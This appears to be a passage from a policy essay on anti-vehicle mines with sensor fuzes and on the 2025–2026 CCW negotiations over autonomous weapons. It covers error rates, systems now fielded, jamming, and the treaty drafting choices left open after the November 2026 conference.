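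This calculation assumes that the error rate is the same for every encounter, that traffic continues after an explosion, and that soldiers replace any mine that fires. The expected number of wrongful detonations is the same whether or not the mines err independently, but the way those detonations are distributed changes. If errors are independent, there is about a 45% chance of at least one wrongful detonation. If all ten mines run the same software and make the same errors, the chance falls to about 6%, but all ten could fire at the same unusual lorry.

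A manufacturer could test part of this by putting sensors without explosives beside a busy road. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million independent encounters without an error. Ten sensors on the road in the example would record that many encounters in 150 days, but the encounters would not be independent because the same commuters would pass repeatedly.

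The only accuracy figure a government has offered is much less demanding. The Russian Federation's *О чувствительности взрывателей наземных мин, отличных от противопехотных* (2003), a working paper for the CCW on the sensitivity of anti-vehicle fuzes, puts the probability that a modern fuze classifies its target at more than 0.95. On this and other grounds, Russia called humanitarian concern about the mines somewhat exaggerated. Russia gave no test data and did not explain which types of error the figure includes. The figure might mean that a fuze recognises 95% of tanks, in which case it would not show how often a fuze mistakes a bus for a tank.

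If it did mean that 5% of civilian vehicles set off the mine, the mine would have a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of surviving a hundred of them. On the road in the example, a hundred vehicles pass in a little over an hour. An army would be unlikely to choose such a mine for an open road, so Russia either meant something else or assumed no civilian traffic. The paper does argue that troops usually lay these mines on the enemy's routes, away from where civilians live.

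Russia cited a trigger force of more than 1,000 newtons for pressure fuzes, the weight of about 102 kg. That is well below the 150 kg minimum that some of the ICRC's experts recommended. Russia also described the safety margin of fuzes set between 500 and 1,000 newtons as fairly high, although many adults could set off a fuze at the lower end of that range by standing on it.

### The mines in service or on sale

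The weapon most similar to the mine Sauer imagines is the PARM NextGen from TDW, a German subsidiary of the missile maker MBDA. *TDW details its PARM NextGen antitank mine* (Valpolini, 2024) reports that it replaces the cable with vibration and acoustic sensors that wake an infrared sensor, and that soldiers can arm it or make it safe by radio. TDW planned the first deliveries for late 2026. Russia's PTKM-1R, which appeared in Ukraine in 2022, compares a vehicle's sound and ground vibration with a stored database before launching a warhead above the vehicle (Senft, 2022, *Russian PTKM-1R Top-attack Anti-vehicle Mine Documented in Ukraine*). Forces News' *The PTKM-1R* describes it as designed to ignore civilian vehicles.

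Other mines have simpler sensors or broader targets. The Sentry uses seismic and magnetic sensors and an encrypted radio network. The Czech Republic ordered at least 10,000 of them, according to *Protitankové miny SENTRY* (2024) by the supplier, STV GROUP. Lithuania has also received some, and its Ministry of National Defence says the mine identifies "hostile targets" but doesn't explain how it would distinguish an enemy lorry from a civilian one. The US Army first fielded its XM204 in Europe on 4 December 2025 (Chambers, *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*, 2026). Each XM204 launches submunitions with their own sensors, and it is intended for use against both soft-skinned and armoured vehicles, according to Janes' *Textron's XM204 top-attack anti-tank mine cleared for export to US partners* (2024). A target profile that includes unarmoured lorries is much harder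 to separate from civilian traffic than the profile of a T-72.

The Ukrainian company Zmiyar instead makes a fuze that sends sensor readings to an operator, who decides whether to detonate the mine, according to Militarnyi's *Up to 200 Mines per One Controller* (2025). Used that way, the minefield is closer to a remote-controlled weapon than an autonomous one, though one person may have to watch up to 200 mines.

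None of these suppliers or armies gives a false-positive rate in these accounts. Janes reports that TDW's managing director claimed a 100% hit probability for the current PARM if soldiers deploy it correctly, but that figure doesn't measure how often the weapon would hit a civilian vehicle, such as a bus, by mistake.

Sauer expects armies to want each new mine to be more discriminating than the last. Recent purchases only partly support this. Germany, Latvia and Norway agreed in April 2025 to buy the older, cable-triggered PARM, a year after TDW presented the NextGen version, according to DefenseMirror's *Germany, Latvia & Norway Sign Deal to Obtain DM 22 Anti-tank Mines* (2025). An earlier German order of 2,600 cost €67.8 million, or about €26,000 each, so even the old version is too expensive to lay three deep along a front. Better sensors may save civilians where armies can afford them,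 but an army that needs hundreds of thousands of mines will probably still lay cheap ones.

### Errors, jamming and wider use

A test beside a peaceful road would not reproduce wartime conditions, in which soldiers drive civilian pickups, civilians drive old army lorries, and mud and snow cover sensors. Armies would also be tempted to broaden the target profile. Article 36 points out that a very narrow profile can miss real targets when the sensor data does not match closely enough, and a commander who had watched tanks drive past mines that did not detonate would have good reason to want a broader one.

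Sauer acknowledges that small changes to an image can fool computer vision, and that an enemy might trick a mine that relied on a camera into firing at a minivan. He suggests keeping the cable as a physical check. This would protect the minivan, which is too light to trigger it, but not a heavily loaded lorry.

Remote control depends on a radio link, and Sauer leaves open what should happen when the link fails. If the mine switches itself off, an enemy can disable the minefield by jamming the signal. If it stays armed, civilians lose the protection the radio was meant to provide. The PARM NextGen's remote control works over only "several hundred meters", Valpolini reports, so troops who have retreated farther cannot switch the mines off. Civilians then depend on the time limit, which makes the mine safe after 30 days.

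Armies may also use a mine more freely because they trust it. A mine with a tenth of the error rate does as much harm if ten times as many civilian vehicles are exposed to it. Senft notes that an army could leave a networked mine in place much longer, since the mine would not have to self-destruct. A US specification he quotes called for up to six months on standby and 30 days in a pre-armed mode. Networked fuzes may make anti-personnel minefields more attractive too. Euromaidan Press' *Mesh networked “smart mines” under development by Poland, Estonia, Ukraine* (2026) presents the mines' sensors as a way to detect people and alert nearby troops, and reports that Poland plans anti-personnel minefields on its borders with Belarus and Kaliningrad. This does not prove that precision causes wider use, because Russia's invasion had already increased demand for mines of every kind.

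Some armies do not put civilian safety first. In August 2025, Ukrainian police found PTM-3 anti-tank mines, which have a magnetic sensor, on a Russian drone. They said Ukrainian forces had shot it down over the Sumy region. SOFX's *Russia Uses Shahed Drones to Deploy PTM-3 Anti-Tank Mines in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the drone had dropped part of its load over civilian roads. A better sensor would help drivers there only if Russia chose to pay for it.

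Sauer makes a good case that a discriminating mine is better than a crude one on the same road. His argument supports allowing the discriminating mine, but it gives no reason to keep the crude one legal and implies that armies should replace it.

### Is the landmine campaign a good model?

Sauer wants binding rules on human control, but he doubts that the landmine ban shows how to get them. He and the political scientist Elvira Rosert compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, and concluded that the newer campaign had copied the earlier ones too closely.

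Anti-personnel mines are recognisable objects that cause a characteristic injury, so campaigners could photograph people who had lost legs, collect figures from field hospitals and explain the problem in a sentence. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It causes no distinctive injury, and a drone that selects its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot steers. The phrase "killer robots" also made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped governments that wanted to call the talks premature.

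Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied too much on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. This claim had worked against landmines, but better sensors could make it obsolete. They recommended arguing from human dignity instead, and asking for a duty to keep human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also advised the campaign to stay in the CCW, although the landmine campaign had left it. When the landmine talks moved elsewhere, states had already come to agree on a ban, and Canada took the lead. In early 2020, only 30 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and no comparable leader had appeared. They suggested the CCW could decide by majority vote, which its rules do not forbid.

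Rosert and Sauer's advice concerns how to win a treaty, so it does not settle whether it was right to ban anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines in 1997. A ban on target profiles that represent people also avoids part of their objection, because lawyers would have to ask what the sensor is meant to detect and would not need to define autonomous weapons as a class. A ban also does not always need a long list of victims. States prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before armies were using them widely, and Rosert and Sauer attribute this partly to how easily people can imagine going blind. It is harder to picture what distinguishes death by an autonomous weapon from other deaths, especially when the victim is a bus passenger killed by a mine meant for troop carriers.

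## The choices a treaty on autonomous weapons has to make

On 4 September 2026 the GGE, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument. Its Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had developed them over two and a half years in a "rolling text" that he revised as governments objected. Governments have not decided whether the elements will become a treaty. The drafting has raised several questions that the mine negotiators faced in 1997.

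### An object or a way of working

Landmines are objects that soldiers can count, collect and blow up, so a government can prove it has given up its stock. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, warns against thinking of autonomous weapons in the same way. An armed drone is not an autonomous weapon when an operator directs it at a particular target, but it becomes part of one if it attacks on instructions from a separate computer and sensor. Article 36 therefore wants rules about how people understand and control the process, which fits Sauer's point that engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

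The 1997 treaty also classifies mines by how they work, so the contrast with mines is smaller than it looks. But an inspector can examine a mine's fuze, whereas a software update can change a drone's target profile overnight without any outward sign. A treaty that classifies weapons by function will therefore have to rely less on destroying stocks and more on rules of use, backed by records of how armies configured each weapon.

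The GGE chose a functional definition. Paragraph 25 of its report covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The Chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He thinks the new wording could cover a shifting network in which one sensor detects a vehicle, another confirms it and a third device fires. States might then have to review the legality of each sensor as part of a weapon. A minefield whose fuzes share readings by radio could count as one such system.

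Governments and the ICRC disagree about whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* counts them as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, along with sensor-fuzed munitions, which search for a target after release. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does but explicitly excludes mines. The directive sets review procedures, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The US Army calls the XM204 a terrain-shaping munition and Janes calls it an anti-tank mine, so the name could affect whether the directive covers it.

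The sentence the GGE adopted does not name mines, and whether it covers them may depend on the verb "identify". According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the group debated for two years whether the word belonged beside "select" and "engage", and dropped it for a time. A pressure plate arguably selects a target without identifying anything. If lawyers read the word that way, the rules would cover a mine with a camera but not the crudest mines. Manufacturers would then have a reason to keep their sensors simple, although Sauer's improved PARM depends on better ones.

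### Design, capability and use

The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its design, so a government can say it designed a tilt-rod mine for tanks even if a child could push the rod over. The word "intentionally" in Article 2 did not settle such cases.

A test based on what actually triggers a weapon would cover mines with tilt rods, but it would also cover much else, because almost any sensor will respond to a person in some circumstances. A running child may press hard enough to detonate a mine set at 150 kg, and a drone that targets warm engines might dive on people gathered round a stove. If one such event made a weapon anti-personnel, the ban would cover most autonomous weapons used on land. Drafters who chose this test would have to specify how easily a person must be able to trigger a weapon for it to count as anti-personnel, as the ICRC's experts tried to do when they recommended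 a minimum pressure.

The GGE avoided the language of design in its basic definition, paragraph 25. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair stated for the record on the last day that neither a system's intended purpose nor its main function decides whether the paragraph covers it. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals in those terms. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by calling its autonomous mode secondary, which is the kind of loophole that "primarily designed" created for mines in 1996. But paragraph 25 determines only which weapons are autonomous. The group's draft of July 2026 had no separate rule for weapons that target people, so it needed no test for identifying them.

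The ICRC wanted to add both the rule and the test. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on developing or using systems "designed or used in such a manner to be triggered by" a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or systems whose target profile otherwise represents people. The words about presence, proximity and contact match the mine treaty's, but "or used" goes further. It could cover an army that laid a mine with a 30 kg threshold across a footpath, whatever the manufacturer had intended. A government might still reply that it had used the mine against lorries and that the pedestrian was an accident. Unless drafters specify that foreseeable triggering is enough, they could repeat the Oslo argument.

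### People and military objectives by nature

The ICRC also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. A civilian bus that carries soldiers is a military objective only because of its use. If the soldiers get off before the weapon strikes, the bus is a civilian object again, though its outline has not changed.

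The two limits overlap, but a limit to military objectives does not by itself clearly protect people, because in the law of war the term "military objective" can include soldiers. The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states restrict use to "military objects". Read literally, that rules out people as targets without mentioning them. By July the restriction had gone, and the ICRC complained that its removal and the lack of any ban on targeting people significantly undermined the text. When the Chair listed his main revisions on 3 September, he did not mention adding either rule.

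According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent. On that account, the limit would restrict armies little. It would restrict them more in a land war in which soldiers drive civilian pickups. An attacker could switch to pickups to get past a minefield or a drone patrol, and civilians in similar pickups might then face more danger from weapons that people aim. The defender could still fire at the pickups under human control, but would lose the advantage of a weapon that no one has to watch. This is a stronger objection than Russia's general one. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a September meeting at which Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

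The mine case suggests that the limit should also apply to the profile. An army lorry is usually a military objective by nature, but a sensor may not be able to distinguish it from a civilian lorry of the same make. A rule that limited only the targets would let a commander program the weapon to attack army lorries and call each attack on a civilian one an error. Requiring the profile to cover only things that are military by nature would prevent that and rule out weight alone as a trigger.

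A ban can also be narrow in the acts it forbids. The 1997 treaty went well beyond use and required members to destroy their stocks in peacetime. The December draft had a milder equivalent, under which states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a small exception for training. The Chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Even the ICRC's proposed ban covers only development and use, so its wording would let a state keep or sell anti-personnel systems it already had.

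### Rules for the weapons that stay legal

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states "should" ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". States should also ensure that people can switch the weapon off in good time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

For the ten mines beside a busy road in the earlier example, cutting the armed period from 30 days to three lowers encounters with civilian vehicles from 600,000 to 60,000. This reduces the expected number of wrongful detonations as much as making the sensor ten times more accurate would, and a time limit is much easier to check than an error rate. A cap on strikes limits the worst case. Ten mines can fire only ten times before soldiers replace them, however bad the software is, but a squadron of drones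 that keeps rearming can go on striking unless a rule limits the number of strikes.

The draft sets no maximum for any of them, so an army could name a duration of six months and say that it had complied. Mine law has a similar weakness, since the self-destruction rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines applies only "to the extent feasible". *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asks for the draft's measures on testing, training and legal review to become legal requirements. Türkiye took the opposite position in September, putting on record that references to human judgement and control create no legal standards beyond existing law.

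A treaty could also require that civilians be kept away. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The December draft was weaker, with a "defined perimeter" meant to "minimize the likelihood" of harm. Experience with mines is a reason to doubt both versions, because fences decay and people ignore signs. Fences won't decay during a two-hour drone patrol, but they can during a three-month deployment along a front.

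Article 36 warned in 2012 that a commander might weigh a whole week of strikes in a single judgement. The ICRC maintains that existing law already requires users to make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. On this view, a commander who expected the drones to destroy fifteen army lorries and five civilian cars could not offset the cars against the lorries. The draft refers to distinction, proportionality and precautions but contains no such strike-by-strike rule. Governments that disagree about the law could therefore accept the same text and apply it differently.

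A commander also has to know what matches the profile. Article 36 asks that users sufficiently understand a weapon before using it, including the conditions that would make it apply force. In July the GGE's draft contained requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC wanted to keep. On 3 September the Chair changed a related duty so that states would only have to ensure that the weapon "can be understood", because he thought that understanding itself was hard to ensure. A manual might satisfy that duty even if the officer who launched the drones had never read it. If the drones then struck an ambulance, the officer could still say that nobody had realised ambulances matched the profile.

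### Exemptions with conditions

The 1997 treaty left anti-vehicle mines outside its prohibitions and attached almost no conditions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treats a comparable weapon more carefully. Cluster munitions scatter small explosive submunitions over an area, many of which fail to explode and later injure civilians. The convention bans them but exempts munitions that meet five tests. Each munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and every submunition must weigh more than 4 kg, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, is exempt.

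A manufacturer has to build these features into the weapon, and an outside expert can check most of them by examining it. In 1997 states could have set similar conditions for anti-vehicle mines, such as detectable metal and a limited life. But none of the five tests concerns accuracy. A submunition that homed in on a single bus would meet the third test as well as one that homed in on a tank. The tests also don't restrict where an army fires the shell. They deal well with duds and scattered explosions, which were the problem in 2008, but would not be enough for a weapon whose main risk is choosing the wrong target.

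Article 36 would rather regulate missile-defence guns than ban or exempt them. Their users know what makes them fire, can control where and for how long they operate, and aim them at incoming weapons, so their use could meet the ordinary duties. A treaty that covered them would still apply if an army used one carelessly near an airport. Some governments have preferred to discuss only "lethal" autonomous weapons, partly to keep such systems out. The Chair's reading of paragraph 25 makes that harder, because its test is whether a system is capable of killing.

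Paragraph 25 may contain a less obvious exemption. The Chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel planning or carrying out an attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that makes its own choice from a class of targets, such as every T-72 in a valley, stays within the definition. This implies that a weapon used against a formation people have picked out can fall outside it. That is sensible for a salvo at five tanks in a field, but the Chair's explanation doesn't limit the size of the group or the time between identifying it and striking it. If civilian cars join a column in between, the earlier human decision may be no better than that of a soldier who laid a mine there a week before.

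### What the November 2026 conference left for later

*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* describes the ICRC's proposal as a two-tier approach. States would prohibit the worst systems, including those that target people, and restrict the others. In 1997 states adopted only the equivalent of the first tier for mines, a ban on anti-personnel mines, and the later CCW talks on anti-vehicle mines failed. The GGE's July draft had the opposite gap, with general rules on control but no ban on systems that target people.

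Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September text fell short of the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Governments disagreed about what to do with it. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards binding rules.

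On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's review conference, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Seven countries had suggested finishing in 2027. Six days later a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

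The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. At its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The conference decided that the GGE would continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). This decision kept Schialer's end date but not his commitment to a protocol.

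Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can hold up the result in 2028. A government that dislikes binding rules can refuse to recommend them. It can also accept the text in principle but demand deletions before agreeing to it, as some delegations did with the paragraph on manufacture. The CCW adopted its last protocol in 2003. Article 36 (2024) expected the consensus practice to weaken the rolling text and prevent a treaty. It wants negotiations that are open to every state and give no country a veto.

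States could adopt a treaty that way without the United States and Russia, as they did with mines. They would then have to decide whether the treaty should cover both tiers. If it banned only weapons that target people and left the rest to the GGE, any party to the CCW, including one that had refused to join the ban, could block rules for drones that target lorries.
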